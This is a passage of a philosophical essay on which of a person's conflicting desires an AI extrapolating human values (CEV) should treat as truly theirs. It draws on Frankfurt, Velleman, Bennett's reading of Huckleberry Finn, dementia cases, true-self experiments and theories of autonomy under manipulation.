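"Identification and Wholeheartedness" describes how a divided person becomes wholehearted. The person decides for one of two competing desires and makes the other an outlaw, rather than just ranking it lower. The rejected desire may persist, but it now opposes the person and not just the other desire. Frankfurt compared this to the body healing itself, except that the body gets rid of an infection and the person may have to live with the outlaw. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) gives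 the example of a father who suddenly has a desire to kill the son he loves. Frankfurt accepts that the desire is real but denies that it gives the father any reason to kill his son, even a weak one that his love outweighs. The desire has no place in the order of his preferences. Armstrong's method, by contrast, would start by giving it a weight.

Miriam can't easily do the same, because both of her competing views are about what should move her. By 1992, Frankfurt had given up the idea that an act of will could end ambivalence. MIT OpenCourseWare notes on the essay say that he doesn't apply this model to first-order desires, which are only impulses, so one can prevail over another without anyone deciding anything. If Miriam resolves on Monday to be devout, the resolution comes from the part of her that already wanted to be, and on Tuesday she may look at it as a sceptic.

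### What a person cares about

Frankfurt's later work is about caring, which might give an extrapolation a firmer basis than wishes do. Frankfurt contrasts caring with an idle inclination to flick away a crumb. Someone with that inclination may be quite willing to act on it, but he wouldn't mind if it disappeared. When people care about something, they also want to go on wanting it. They count neglecting the desire as a lapse, and they try to revive it if it starts to fade.

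An AI could look for this kind of behaviour. Many people who wish they were more patient forget the wish for years at a time, but Miriam doesn't forget hers. When a busy term made her prayers mechanical, she went on a retreat, and when she came home too ready to agree with everybody, she reread the arguments that had first made her doubt. Her caring also extends over time, unlike a wish she reports on one particular day.

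Frankfurt adds that people can't help caring about some things. They can't start or stop loving someone just by deciding to, and he thinks nearly everyone cares in this way about staying alive, avoiding crippling injury, having some contact with other people, and escaping chronic pain and endless boredom. He calls such limits on what people can care about or bring themselves to do "volitional necessities." For him, what a person should care about depends on what that person does in fact care about.

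Frankfurt comes close to extrapolation in a footnote, where he allows that his view may need to include what people would care about if they were properly acquainted with it. He says that this would be a question of fact too. He also observes that vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about health. An AI can add many such means to the list of what is important to a person without giving them a new end. Proper acquaintance might give them a new end, but Frankfurt doesn't explain how much acquaintance is proper, or whether Miriam would get it from a year in a convent or a year in a laboratory.

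What a person can't help caring about is harder to fake than a wish and doesn't change with a mood. But Frankfurt means only that the person can't change it by deciding to. An AI that simulates Miriam could change anything she cares about. What she can't help caring about would be protected only if the designers made it a rule to leave such cares in place, and that rule would also preserve a man's helpless devotion to a brother who is ruining him, even if he wishes to be free of it.

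The addict can't help craving his drug either. To exclude the craving, Frankfurt requires the person to endorse the motive that constrains him and to be unable to stop endorsing it. Velleman (2020) describes this requirement in *Self to Self* and suspects that it brings back the regress, since the person would presumably have to endorse that inability too.

Even if we know what a person cares about, we may not be able to identify a single ideal for them. In a dissertation, van Gils (2019) quotes Frankfurt's claim that what a person cares about, together with a wholehearted ordering of it, answers the question of how to live. Miriam has no such ordering. The cares that nearly everyone shares don't help her, because a believer and a sceptic both want to be healthy and to have company. Frankfurt accepts that two necessities can conflict, as when Agamemnon, who loves both his daughter and the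 army he commands, must sacrifice one to the other. What Miriam cares about is therefore better evidence about each of her ideals, but it gives no reason to extrapolate her towards one rather than the other.

### Three rules for Miriam

An AI could leave the matter open. Yudkowsky proposes this for humankind wherever its course is unpredictable, and he says a young AI should never guess when there is too much spread and muddle. Instead, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. In Miriam's case, the AI would not help her towards either ideal, but would try to keep both lives available.

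This respects the fact that the decision is hers, but some decisions won't wait. If her daughter starts school in September, the girl will go to a religious school or a secular one, and an AI that declines to take part leaves the choice to Miriam's mood when she fills in the form. Spread may also be the wrong test. If the AI predicts that Miriam will still be torn at eighty, however her life goes, then her future attitude is quite predictable, and the AI is waiting for a decision it doesn't expect her to make. Her volition would count as muddled instead, since she will reproach herself whichever she chooses. Under the coherence rules Yudkowsky first proposed, muddled opposition counts for less. Miriam would then have less say about the place of religion in the world than a neighbour who has never doubted, although Miriam has thought about it far more.

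The rule also shouldn't imply that neither ideal is hers, since she has worked for both for years. It is more accurate to say that both are hers and neither has the authority to overrule the other.

Another rule would let reflection settle the conflict. The AI would simulate Miriam thinking, reading and talking for as long as it takes, and would then act on what the simulated Miriam wants. This is plainly right where a mistake causes the division. If she believes that her congregation would expel anyone who taught evolution, when in fact half its members are biologists, then telling her about them may remove most of the conflict, as telling Fred about the boxes changed his choice.

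But suppose no fact is missing. As a made-up example, suppose a torn Miriam has a 6% chance each year of becoming wholeheartedly devout and a 4% chance of becoming wholeheartedly secular, and that once settled she stays settled. The AI simulates 100 Miriams, and on average they divide as follows.

| Simulated years | Still torn | Devout | Secular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 59 | 25 | 16 |
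| 10 | 35 | 39 | 26 |
| 20 | 12 | 53 | 35 |

If the AI treats reflection as finished only when the conflict has gone, it runs every simulation until nobody is torn and reports about 60 devout Miriams and 40 secular ones, all wholehearted. The AI might conclude that Miriam was always one or the other under the surface, though after ten years more than a third of them were neither. The stopping rule produced this unity, because the AI kept running any simulation in which Miriam was still torn.

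The settled Miriams wouldn't correct this mistake. A devout Miriam can say she had been a believer all along but was afraid to admit it, and a secular one can say the same about her doubts. Each would be selecting from the same past. If the AI picks the devout life because it came up 60 times in 100, the real Miriam gets an ideal she might well have given up, and the only thing in its favour is a difference between 6% and 4%.

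In 1987 Frankfurt held that a person becomes whole by making up his own mind. On that view, a simulated Miriam's decision makes only the simulated Miriam whole. In 1992 he held that nobody becomes whole by deciding to. On that view, the simulation shows something that might happen to Miriam, which could still be a useful forecast. She might like to know that most versions of her eventually stop worrying, or that the ones who move abroad usually become secular. She could take that into account when a job abroad comes up.

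A more cautious rule is for the AI to act only where both ideals agree. The devout Miriam and the secular Miriam would both look after her sick father, keep her promises, and give part of her income away. The AI can help with these without predicting who she will become or favoring one ideal over the other.

An AI that promoted only what both of Miriam's ideals contain would leave out what she cares about most. Morning prayer appears only in the devout ideal, and the book she would like to write against religious authority appears only in the secular one. The AI would help her lead a decent life, but without either of the things that make her want to be one woman or the other. Agreement about an action can also hide disagreement about its purpose. The devout Miriam gives away a tenth of her income because God commands it, and the secular Miriam gives to whatever charity does the most good,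 so they will disagree about where the money goes when the congregation's roof leaks.

The two idealized Miriams may even agree against the actual one. She goes to services on most Friday evenings, sings, and doesn't ask herself whether she believes the words. The devout Miriam would call this lukewarm and the secular Miriam would call it dishonest, so both would want her to stop doing it this way. But this habit has let her live with her two ideals for fifteen years, and the AI would end it because two people who don't have her conflict agree that it should. To avoid this, the AI would have to count the present Miriam as a third party to the agreement.

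The safest combination of these is probably to correct her factual errors, help where both ideals and the present Miriam agree, and leave the rest to her. She will sometimes have to choose a school before she is ready, as other parents do.

### Wholeheartedness as wishful thinking

All of this assumes that Miriam's division is a problem. In "Identification and Identity", reprinted in *Self to Self*, Velleman suspects that people accept Frankfurt's picture because they would like it to be true. They fear that anger might overwhelm their love, or that doubt might overwhelm their commitments, and it comforts them to think that the love belongs to their real self and the anger comes from outside it. Velleman objects to basing a picture of how people are made on how they would like to be, though not to basing an ideal of the self on how people are made.

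Velleman's main evidence is Sigmund Freud's patient, the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. The Rat Man had thoughts of harm coming to his father, but insisted that these were only trains of thought, not wishes. He directed his hostile feelings at himself and at Freud. He would do something and undo it, or think something and contradict it. Freud traced the illness to the way the Rat Man had repressed his hatred, and Velleman notes that this closely resembles making a desire an outlaw. Velleman thinks the Rat Man should have accepted that he was ambivalent about his father, because anger towards someone we love becomes more manageable when it mixes with our other feelings about them.

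If this is right, it matters a lot for CEV, because the wish to be undivided is probably one of the most common wishes people have about themselves. An AI that extrapolated the Rat Man towards the person he wished to be would produce a man who had never hated his father, and so would grant the wish that made him ill.

Frankfurt can reply that the Rat Man hid his hatred rather than rejecting it. Wholeheartedness requires a person to take a stand on his desires, and nobody can take a stand on a desire while disguising it as something else. Velleman anticipates this reply and grants that Frankfurt doesn't recommend repression, but doubts that consciously expelling the hatred would have been much healthier. Frankfurt's later work weakens the reply, because in his 2004 lectures he describes people as putting up "barriers of repression and inhibition" against unacceptable desires, sometimes without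 being aware of it.

A better reply distinguishes what a person feels from what he counts as a reason. The Rat Man could admit that he hates his father, talk about it, learn from it why he keeps undoing things, and still not count the hatred as a reason when deciding how to treat him. Frankfurt says that alien thoughts and impulses can reveal something significant about what is going on in a person's mind. This reply answers the charge about repression, and it works well for the father with the murderous impulse but less well for the Rat Man. If the Rat Man's father had wronged him, his anger might have been a reason to speak up, and excluding it from every decision would have protected his father more than him.

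Velleman also denies that changing a deep commitment ends a person's existence. Frankfurt wrote that after Agamemnon betrayed such a commitment, the person he had been no longer existed. Velleman answers that the story depends on the same man coming home and being murdered by his wife. He describes fundamentalist Christian students who find a class discussion of same-sex marriage threatening to their identities. He thinks their religious commitment is central to their *self-image*, the picture of themselves that organises their other beliefs about who they are. If they changed their minds, they would lose their grasp of who they were for a time and then form a new picture. That justifies some resistance, but less than a threat to their existence would.

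So Miriam would survive becoming wholly secular, and an extrapolated self isn't a different person merely because it has lost one of her ideals. But its new single-mindedness may still not be her own, because a person can survive a change that she didn't make and wouldn't have wanted, as people do after a head injury.

### In defence of ambivalence

Other philosophers go further and hold that ambivalence is often a sound response. Someone may have to choose between her own work and her family when both deserve her time. If she understands the reasons on both sides, she will still feel their pull after she has chosen, and a woman who felt no pull would be failing to appreciate some of those reasons. On this view, a wholehearted Agamemnon is worse than a divided one, because he can kill his daughter without any part of him opposing it. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* similarly criticises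 the model of integrity on which inner harmony is healthy and consistency of will is an ethical ideal. Lippitt (2015), in *Forgiveness and the Rat Man*, argues that an important kind of forgiveness includes an ambivalence that an ideal of wholeheartedness can't easily accommodate.

Frankfurt can accept some of this. A wholehearted person may regret what she gives up. A woman who has chosen her family can miss her laboratory every day and still have no doubt about which desire she wants to act on. Frankfurt and his opponents disagree about someone who acts while still siding with both desires. He thinks she defeats part of herself whatever she does, while they think she may have seen that no single answer does justice to her situation. Miriam, who has taught and prayed for fifteen years, seems capable of acting.

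*On Being Wholeheartedly Ambivalent* (2014) raises a possibility that neither side has to rule out, that someone might be ambivalent about her own will and still be wholehearted. Miriam might be glad to be torn. She may think her doubts keep her faith from becoming smug and her faith keeps her doubts from becoming a pose. She would then be undivided about wanting to keep both ideals, and an AI that resolved the conflict for her would take away something that is hers on nearly any test. If she hates being torn, her wish to be whole is her own too, but the AI can't learn from that wish which undivided person she wants to be. People will differ in how they feel about such conflicts, so an AI should ask her about the conflict itself before trying to end it.

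### Wholehearted cruelty

A person can be undivided about something terrible. Frankfurt says that the unity of a free will is purely structural and implies nothing about what the person wants. Suppose a prison guard enjoys humiliating inmates, wants to be the kind of man who enjoys it, and seeks out harsher colleagues whenever he feels himself going soft. He cares about cruelty in Frankfurt's full sense. The case for calling his values his own is stronger than the case for saying that either of Miriam's ideals speaks for her.

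David Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Frankfurt agrees that a man with this preference need not have made an error of logic, but calls him volitionally irrational, because other people couldn't bring themselves to make his choice. A man who loved suffering for its own sake would have a deformed will without being mistaken, and nobody could reason with him about his ends. Other people would have grounds for horror, but the ends would still be his own. The guard is less strange than Hume's man, since plenty of ordinary people have enjoyed cruelty.

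Extrapolating such a man towards the person he wishes to be would make him worse. An ambivalent guard would be safer to extrapolate, because an AI that took his shame seriously could use it as a guide. But an AI that treated his ambivalence as a defect and resolved it might remove the shame.

Yudkowsky considers the problem for humankind as a whole. He supposes that only 20% of people are kind, care about kindness, or would come to care about it under extrapolation. The other 80% wouldn't vote to torture themselves, but they might adopt a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since they would lose nothing by it. They might also rewrite the procedure so that the 20% no longer count. He thinks it unlikely that most people have no wish to be better, but he says his intuition about this is worthless as reasoning and admits that CEV as he construes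 it allows this outcome.

He refuses to rig the procedure against it. In his view, programmers who adjusted a running CEV to get the answers they liked would be taking over the world, and they might exclude something that made more sense than they realised. He would let them shut the process down but not steer its results. If the first attempt turned out badly, they might start instead from an idealised generic human, perhaps with an initial push towards altruism, or from an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. He would allow about three attempts, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, and would consider programmers who needed many more incompetent. He would also decline to help people get some things even if they coherently wanted them.

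These fallbacks might well produce a kinder world, but they drop the requirement that the values be the person's own. An idealised generic human is not an actual person, and the guard could truthfully say that such a human's values had never been his. His prisoners would be glad of the change, but their claim against him doesn't depend on what he would want at his best.

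## Values a person holds without endorsing them

Unlike the prison guard, who is wholehearted about something terrible, Huckleberry Finn, the narrator of Mark Twain's novel, is ashamed of a kind feeling. He has helped Jim, a slave, run away from his owner. As their raft nears the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck decides that he ought to turn him in, but can't bring himself to do it. Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman each hold that a motive is fully a person's own only if he has a further attitude in favour of it (a volition for Frankfurt, a judgement for Watson and a policy for Bratman). Huck has no such attitude in favour of helping Jim. Either his concern for Jim isn't really his, or a value can be a person's own without his endorsing it.

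### Sympathy against conscience

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, reads the episode as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. By sympathy he means every sort of fellow-feeling, such as pity or reluctance to bring misfortune on someone, as distinct from a judgement about what one ought to do. Huck has plenty of reasons for giving Jim up. Miss Watson never did him any harm, and he could have paddled ashore and told somebody. When Jim talks of stealing his own children out of slavery, Huck thinks of their owner, a man he doesn't know. After resolving to tell, he feels "light as a feather".

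Huck sets off in the canoe to turn Jim in, and Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. Bennett stresses that Huck doesn't treat this as a reason for anything. He just feels sick. When two men hunting runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck can't get the truth out and says "white", then despises himself for lacking the courage.

Huck resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. He has two desires, wants one of them to move him, and gives in to the other. On Frankfurt's account he has withdrawn from his sympathy, and on Watson's he is like the man who recoils from a divorce that he thinks justified. Bratman would find that Huck has no policy of giving weight to Jim's freedom. If an AI extrapolated Huck towards the person he thinks he ought to be, the extrapolated Huck would answer the slave-hunters promptly and truthfully, and the simplest way to get that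 result is to take away his sympathy. Bennett describes Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century Calvinist who expected something similar in heaven. Edwards held that the saints would feel no pity for the damned, because they would know that God had none and that pity wasn't fitting.

After the lie, Huck decides he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, so he sees no use in learning to do right and resolves to do whatever comes "handiest at the time". This is a policy of a sort, and it stops his conscience from overruling his sympathy. But it would also let him betray Jim on a day when he was angry with him. Bennett thinks people need principles for such days.

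### Correcting Huck's beliefs

CEV would also have Huck know more and think faster. Knowing more facts might not help much, since Miss Watson does own Jim under Missouri law. Late in the novel Huck learns that she has freed Jim in her will. If he had known this sooner, he would not have felt guilty about helping Jim, but he would still have thought it wicked to help anybody else escape. According to Bennett, it never occurs to Huck that nobody can own a person, and so nobody can steal one. That is a moral thought, and he could learn many facts without having it.

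Bennett points out that people can check their principles against their sympathies, and sometimes drop a principle because they can't bear what it leads to. The poet Wilfred Owen went into the First World War an enthusiastic soldier, and what he saw turned him into something close to a pacifist. If Huck spent a year thinking about why he felt sick in the canoe, he might give up his principle that one person can own another. He would then want his sympathy to move him, so it would pass Frankfurt's test. It would also pass Watson's once he judged that acting on it was good, and Bratman's once he adopted a policy of treating it as a reason to act.

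But the result depends on the order in which the AI makes the changes. If it first turns Huck into the person he wishes he were, and then has him reflect for a year, he will have no sympathy left to weigh against the principle and will probably keep it. If he reflects first, he still has his sympathy to weigh against it. Yudkowsky's order gives Huck that chance, because a person knows more and thinks faster before anyone asks him what wisdom is.

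This partly saves the hierarchical test, since a Huck who has thought things through endorses the right desire. But until then the AI had to protect a sympathy that Huck disowned. A defender of the test can say that the sympathy was only evidence of what Huck would endorse. Yudkowsky has something like this in mind when he writes that there may be light in him that he does not realise, "but would acknowledge if shown".

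The reply is harder to defend when we compare Huck with Fred. Both have a feeling and a principle that condemns it. Huck regrets that nobody started him right when he was little, much as Fred hopes to outgrow his hatred. If we protect Huck's sympathy so that it can influence his principle, we should protect Fred's hatred for the same reason, and a year of brooding on Steve might well weaken Fred's principle. The one clear difference in structure is that Fred deceives himself about his motive, whereas Huck knows that a feeling is stopping him and condemns it anyway. So a theory based only on which attitudes oppose which, and on whether the person understands them, will favor the principle over the feeling in both cases.

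CEV can also draw on a person's reactions, whatever kind of person they wish they were. Yudkowsky writes that extrapolated volition should work through the part of a person that looks at an imagined outcome and says "Yuck". He also wants it to reach the moment when people realise with horror that some normal practice is a crime, as slavery was. Huck's sick feeling is the only thing in him that could lead to such a realisation about slavery, so an AI that removed it to satisfy his conscience would defeat one of CEV's stated purposes.

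Sympathy doesn't always win against a person's principles, however. Bennett contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. Himmler told his generals that they had to carry out the murders and remain "decent fellows", and he suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions. Like Frankfurt's physician, he wanted to have a feeling and not to act on it. If an AI corrected his false beliefs about Jews, he would lose some of his reasons for the murders. But he also said that he cared whether other nations starved only so far as Germany needed them as slaves, which is not a factual mistake. Bennett doesn't think sympathy should always win either. For example, a mother should hand her sick child to the doctor even if the child screams at the sight of the doctor.

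Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel, especially its final part, doesn't support the lessons that Bennett and the philosopher Nomy Arpaly draw from it. Even if Clarke is right about the novel, a boy like the one Bennett describes could exist, and an extrapolator might have to work out his values.

### Depth and caring instead of endorsement

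Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, reject the idea that reason or higher-order volition is a person's real self. They hold that praise and blame depend on how well the motives behind an act are integrated into the whole personality. A motive is better integrated the deeper it is and the less it conflicts with the person's other deep beliefs and desires. They say that Huck's act shows him to be "a good boy with his heart in the right place".

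Their theory is about responsibility, but it is easy to extend to extrapolation. An extrapolator who followed it would preserve the motives that run deep in a person and fit with much else in him, whether or not he approves of them. An addict's craving may be very strong, but it fits badly if it spoils his friendships, work and plans. A stronger craving would usually do more damage to the other things he cares about, and so fit even worse. This is an advantage over Armstrong's method, in which a craving that grew strong enough counted as what the addict wanted.

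Huck's case is less clear-cut than it looks. Bennett quotes, with approval, a critic who says that Huck cares about honesty and gratitude, and that both require him to give Jim up. These values are also deep in him, and they conflict with his sympathy only because he believes that Jim is Miss Watson's property. Without that belief, he would have nothing dishonest to confess, and his gratitude to Miss Watson would give him no reason to return Jim to her. An extrapolator who wanted to keep as much of Huck as possible would revise the belief and leave the rest. I find this a better argument for preserving his sympathy than the prediction that he would one day endorse it, because it rests on values he already has. But it requires the AI to use integration only for deciding what to keep. An AI that tried to *maximise* integration could remove the sympathy instead, since Huck's remaining values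 would also fit together.

Chandra Sripada identifies the self with what a person cares about. Rudy-Hiller explains in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* that, on this view, caring about something involves wanting to go on wanting it, as it does for Frankfurt. It also involves a tendency to judge the thing favourably and emotions that depend on how it fares. A person needn't endorse any of this, and he can be wrong about what he cares about. Huck fits most of the description, but he would hardly try to revive his concern for Jim if it faded, at least on the morning he sets off to report him.

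Rudy-Hiller objects to any use of a real self in theories of responsibility. He imagines a Huck who overcomes his reluctance and turns Jim in, following a principle that he has absorbed but doesn't care about. This Huck would be to blame, although the act doesn't express who he really is. If that is right, the praise the original Huck deserves is poor evidence that his sympathy is his own, since people may also deserve praise for motives that aren't deep in them. Better evidence is that the sympathy keeps returning even though he sees every reason to be rid of it.

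The same paper distinguishes accepting a norm from being in its grip. For example, someone who has kept kosher since childhood may suddenly realise that the rules mean nothing to her. If Huck's principle grips him in this way, his endorsement of it isn't his own, and an extrapolation that obeys it serves the conventions of rural Missouri. Rudy-Hiller considers the reply that such a Huck might care about property, and answers that one can redescribe almost any act as expressing some care.

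Someone who defends the endorsement requirement could weaken it instead. Gorman distinguishes weakness of will from compulsion by asking whether a person, on reflection, would give some weight to acting on the desire for any purpose other than getting rid of it. The unwilling addict might take the drug only to stop the craving, so the craving would fail this test. Huck's sympathy would pass, because he probably does want Jim to get away, and not just to stop feeling sick, even while he thinks it wrong. But the test admits many desires, and Fred's hatred would pass as easily as Huck's sympathy.

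### Infants and people with dementia

Some people have few or no higher-order attitudes. Yudkowsky discusses them when he explains why CEV starts from humankind's combined wishes instead of satisfying each person's extrapolated volition separately. He thinks that the extrapolated wishes of infants, brain-damaged people and people with Alzheimer's disease, taken individually, might lack the moral and social complexity to include what the rest of us would call rescue. A six-month-old doesn't intend to become an adult human. That idea is in its genes and its parents' minds, and an AI that extrapolated only the infant might produce a hugely intelligent creature with an infant's concerns.

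Yudkowsky suspects that most people's extrapolated volitions would forbid this, but he doesn't think the answer is obvious. He imagines a later civilisation asking who we are to judge. He also suggests that humankind might require minds outside some acceptable range to grow into that range, much as it might require a six-year-old to grow into an eighteen-year-old, before deciding where to go from there.

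His worry about the infant is what we would expect from the three theories. On Frankfurt's account an infant is a wanton, so it has no view about which of its desires an AI should count, and no wished-for self to guide the extrapolation. On Watson's account it has no conception of a good life to judge anything by. It also has no policies in Bratman's sense, though a four-year-old who insists on the same three songs at bedtime may have the beginnings of one. The values an AI extrapolated for a six-month-old would be neither the infant's own nor alien to it, because the infant has neither endorsed nor rejected any of its desires.

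I don't think this counts against the theories. We want infants to grow up among people because it is good for them and because their parents love them, not because the adult values are the infants' own. The result is much harder to accept when applied to people who plainly care about things but can't reflect on them.

In *Caring and Internality*, Jaworska (2007) observes that young children and Alzheimer's patients can care, and argues that a motive can be internal to a person who has neither reflected on it nor, contrary to Watson, evaluated it. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) had already disputed Ronald Dworkin's case for following the wishes that people expressed before they developed dementia. Dworkin thought that patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests, which rest on convictions about what makes a life good. According to Oxford University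 Press's discussion questions on the essay, Jaworska holds that valuing doesn't require a conception of one's life as a whole.

Suppose Ines, a retired judge with Alzheimer's disease, has started feeding a stray cat. She saves it part of her lunch, worries when it is late and calms down when it comes. For forty years she thought keeping pets was a waste of affection, and she once told her son never to let her house fill with animals. She no longer remembers saying so, and she couldn't say what sort of person she would like to be.

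On Frankfurt's account, if Ines has no second-order volitions left, the cat is just something she wants. Watson's test depends on what she would defend in a cool moment, and she may no longer be able to defend anything. On Bratman's account, the earlier Ines had a policy about these years, but it no longer guides anything she does, and the illness has cut most of the connections that gave it authority over her. Arpaly and Schroeder would have an extrapolator ask how the attachment fits the rest of her. If she spent her career protecting people who couldn't protect themselves, it may fit better than her old opinion of pets did. Jaworska would have the extrapolator keep the attachment in any case, because Ines cares about the cat.

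An AI that extrapolated Ines's values would presumably start by modelling her with her memory and reasoning restored, and would end up with someone very like the judge, who would give the cat to a neighbour. Anyone would want Ines cured, and she could then decide about the cat herself. But if an AI took the cat away on the judge's behalf before then, it would hurt the Ines who exists now.

### Where observers place the true self

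A contributor to the International Cognition & Culture Institute's *'True self' Journal Club* describes research by the psychologist Nina Strohminger. Families of patients with frontotemporal dementia, which affects moral judgement, reported a stronger sense of having lost the person's "true self" than families of Alzheimer's patients did. The contributor values the data but wants the terms defined more carefully. The families may be detecting the loss of what was deepest in the patient, or they may be mourning what they themselves valued most.

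Experiments suggest that when people judge what belongs to a stranger's true self, their own values matter a great deal. In the first study of Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), observers were more likely to think behaviour reflected a person's true self if they considered it morally good than if they considered it bad. The second study found the same and showed that the answers depended on the observers' own moral values. In one case from this line of research, a man is attracted to men and believes that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals tended to attribute the attraction to his true self, and conservatives the belief. Heiphetz et al. (2018) give the belief that dishonest business practices aren't wrong as another example of something adults were reluctant to attribute to the true self. They note that earlier studies had tested only adults.

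Lee and Feldman, at the University of Hong Kong, repeated the first two studies as a registered report, a format in which reviewers approve the plan before data collection. FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the replication as successful. In the first study, participants read about people who had changed for better or worse and said whether the change reflected the true self. The effect size for the forced-choice version is partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers explained by whether the change was good or bad, leaving aside other measured influences.

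| Study 1, forced choice | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Newman and colleagues (2014) | 0.39 | 0.25 to 0.51 |
| Lee and Feldman (2025) | 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.23 |

The effect was about half as large the second time, and the intervals don't overlap, so the original figure was probably too high. An effect of 0.20 is still large for a study of this kind. It is less certain that the effect holds everywhere. *Nina Strohminger’s response* answers critics who doubted that the findings apply across cultures, and concedes that universality remains unproven.

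In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (2024), Knobe, one of the experimenters, uses these findings to argue against Frankfurt's account of the addict. Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and most people think the craving isn't part of her true self. In a second case, Sandra has a visceral aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it, because all her friends use the drug. Few people would say the aversion isn't really hers, though she rejects it just as the first Sandra rejects her craving. Knobe concludes that people assign to her true self whatever draws her towards the good. To remove the influence of people's views about what is good, he describes a student who longs to study one subject but thinks on reflection that she ought to study another, where an observer has no view about which is better. He writes that most people place the longing in her true self, despite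 her reflective judgement, but the post gives no figures.

Frankfurt can answer that he wasn't describing how ordinary people use the phrase "true self". His theory gives the second Sandra's wish the same standing as the first's, whatever anyone feels about heroin, which counts in its favour. But many readers accept the theory because what it implies about the addict seems right, and if Knobe is correct, this would seem right to them even if the theory were false. The theory therefore loses some support.

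Huck's aversion to betraying Jim is like the second Sandra's aversion to heroin. Readers today call it his true self and think of his conscience as something he absorbed from Missouri society. A slave-owner reading the same chapter might well have thought that his true self was the honest boy who set off in the canoe to turn Jim in. Even the judgement that Fred's principle represents him, and his hatred doesn't, comes easily to people who dislike hatred.

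An AI could pick up the same bias from the people who train it. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (2015) uses five experiments to trace a wider set of moral biases, including one in judgements of what a person *values*, to beliefs about the true self. If a developer paid people to label what somebody really values and trained an AI on the labels, the AI would learn partly what the labellers thought was good. It would then skew its extrapolation of Huck's values towards the labellers' morality and report the result as his own.

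A developer could check for this by giving the AI a mirrored version of each case. If the AI sides with a man's principle over his hatred, it should be able to explain why it sides with Huck's sympathy over his principle, without mentioning that hatred is bad and sympathy good. The argument from honesty and gratitude might pass this check, because it refers only to other parts of Huck's character. If the AI has no such reason, it may still be right to protect the sympathy because Jim's freedom depends on it, but it should say openly that this is why. Huck could dispute the claim that helping Jim is right, but he would have much more trouble disputing the claim that his true self already wants to help.

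## Wished-for selves shaped by pressure, upbringing or an AI

Huck's sympathy suggests that a value can be a person's own even if he doesn't endorse it. Endorsing a value may also not be enough, because somebody else may have shaped the attitudes that lead him to endorse it. Suppose Ruth grew up in a household where daughters waited on their father and brothers, and where a girl who gave her opinion at dinner ate alone for a week. Now an adult and married, she believes that a good woman obeys, and she is ashamed when she answers her husband back. She wishes to be a woman who never feels the urge to.

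Ruth's ideal of obeying her husband passes all three tests. She wants to be moved by her desire to obey, as Frankfurt requires. In a cool moment she would defend obedience as part of a good life, which meets Watson's test. She also meets Bratman's, because she has a standing policy of giving her own wishes no weight against her husband's. An AI that extrapolated her towards the woman she wishes to be would remove her urge to answer back, which may be her only resistance to that ideal.

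Some ideals come from circumstances rather than teaching. The political theorist Jon Elster wrote about adaptive preferences, which people adjust without noticing to fit what they can get, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If Ruth's village had no school for girls over fourteen, she might have come to admire women with no wish to study, even if nobody told her to.

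In his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, Alfred Mele describes a much faster change. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth, an equally gifted colleague, cares about many other things. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he has brainwashers implant a copy of Ann's values in her overnight, without her knowledge. Beth wakes up eager to work, and when she thinks about her new priorities, she approves of them. Ann and Beth now have the same values and attitudes towards them, so a theory based only on a person's present attitudes must give the same verdict on both. Yet most people would say that Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own and Beth's isn't. Bratman can point out that Beth's new policies have no connection with her earlier plans, but after a few years they will be connected with many plans she has made since.

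### How a value came about

Hyun, in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that moving up to higher-order desires can't solve this problem, because indoctrination can produce those too. He requires authentic values to have a causal history free of coercion, manipulation and constraint. Other philosophers have tried to say more exactly what in a value's history matters. John Christman proposed a test in 1991, and Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, examined it. On Christman's account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if three conditions hold:

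- She didn't resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it.
- Her lack of resistance didn't depend on anything that inhibits self-reflection.
- Her reflection was minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Christman's 1991 test gives the expected answer about Beth, who would have resisted the dean's plan if she had known about it. But consider a violinist whose parents forced him to practise. He fought every lesson at nine and loves the instrument at thirty, yet the test implies that this love is not his own because he resisted as a child. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman asks instead whether the person would feel alienated from the value if she reflected on how she came by it, in the light of her life as a whole. The violinist would not, but the new Beth might not either, because she would judge the dean's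 intervention by the values it gave her. Christman can reply that she would notice a break in her life that nothing in her past explains, though she might just think of it as a lucky night.

Mele's own account depends on whether a value bypassed the person's capacities for assessing and controlling her attitudes. Beth had no chance to consider and reject Ann's values, and she can't shed them now. Mele makes an exception for people who arrange such a change themselves, so his verdict would differ if Beth had hired the brainwashers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also requires an autonomous person to be able to reflect critically on her desires and change them as a result.

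Ruth's case is harder for Mele than Beth's, because a small child has few capacities to bypass and everybody gets their first values this way. *Beyond History* explains a distinction of Mele's that helps here, between autonomy in developing an attitude, in continuing to hold it, and in how it influences behaviour. Ruth had no say in acquiring her ideal, but she might still hold it autonomously now if she could give it up. If she once doubted it for a year and came back to it, there is a fair case that it is hers. The case is much weaker if her family taught her that doubt itself is a sin and she has never dared to consider doubting.

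### Frankfurt's reply

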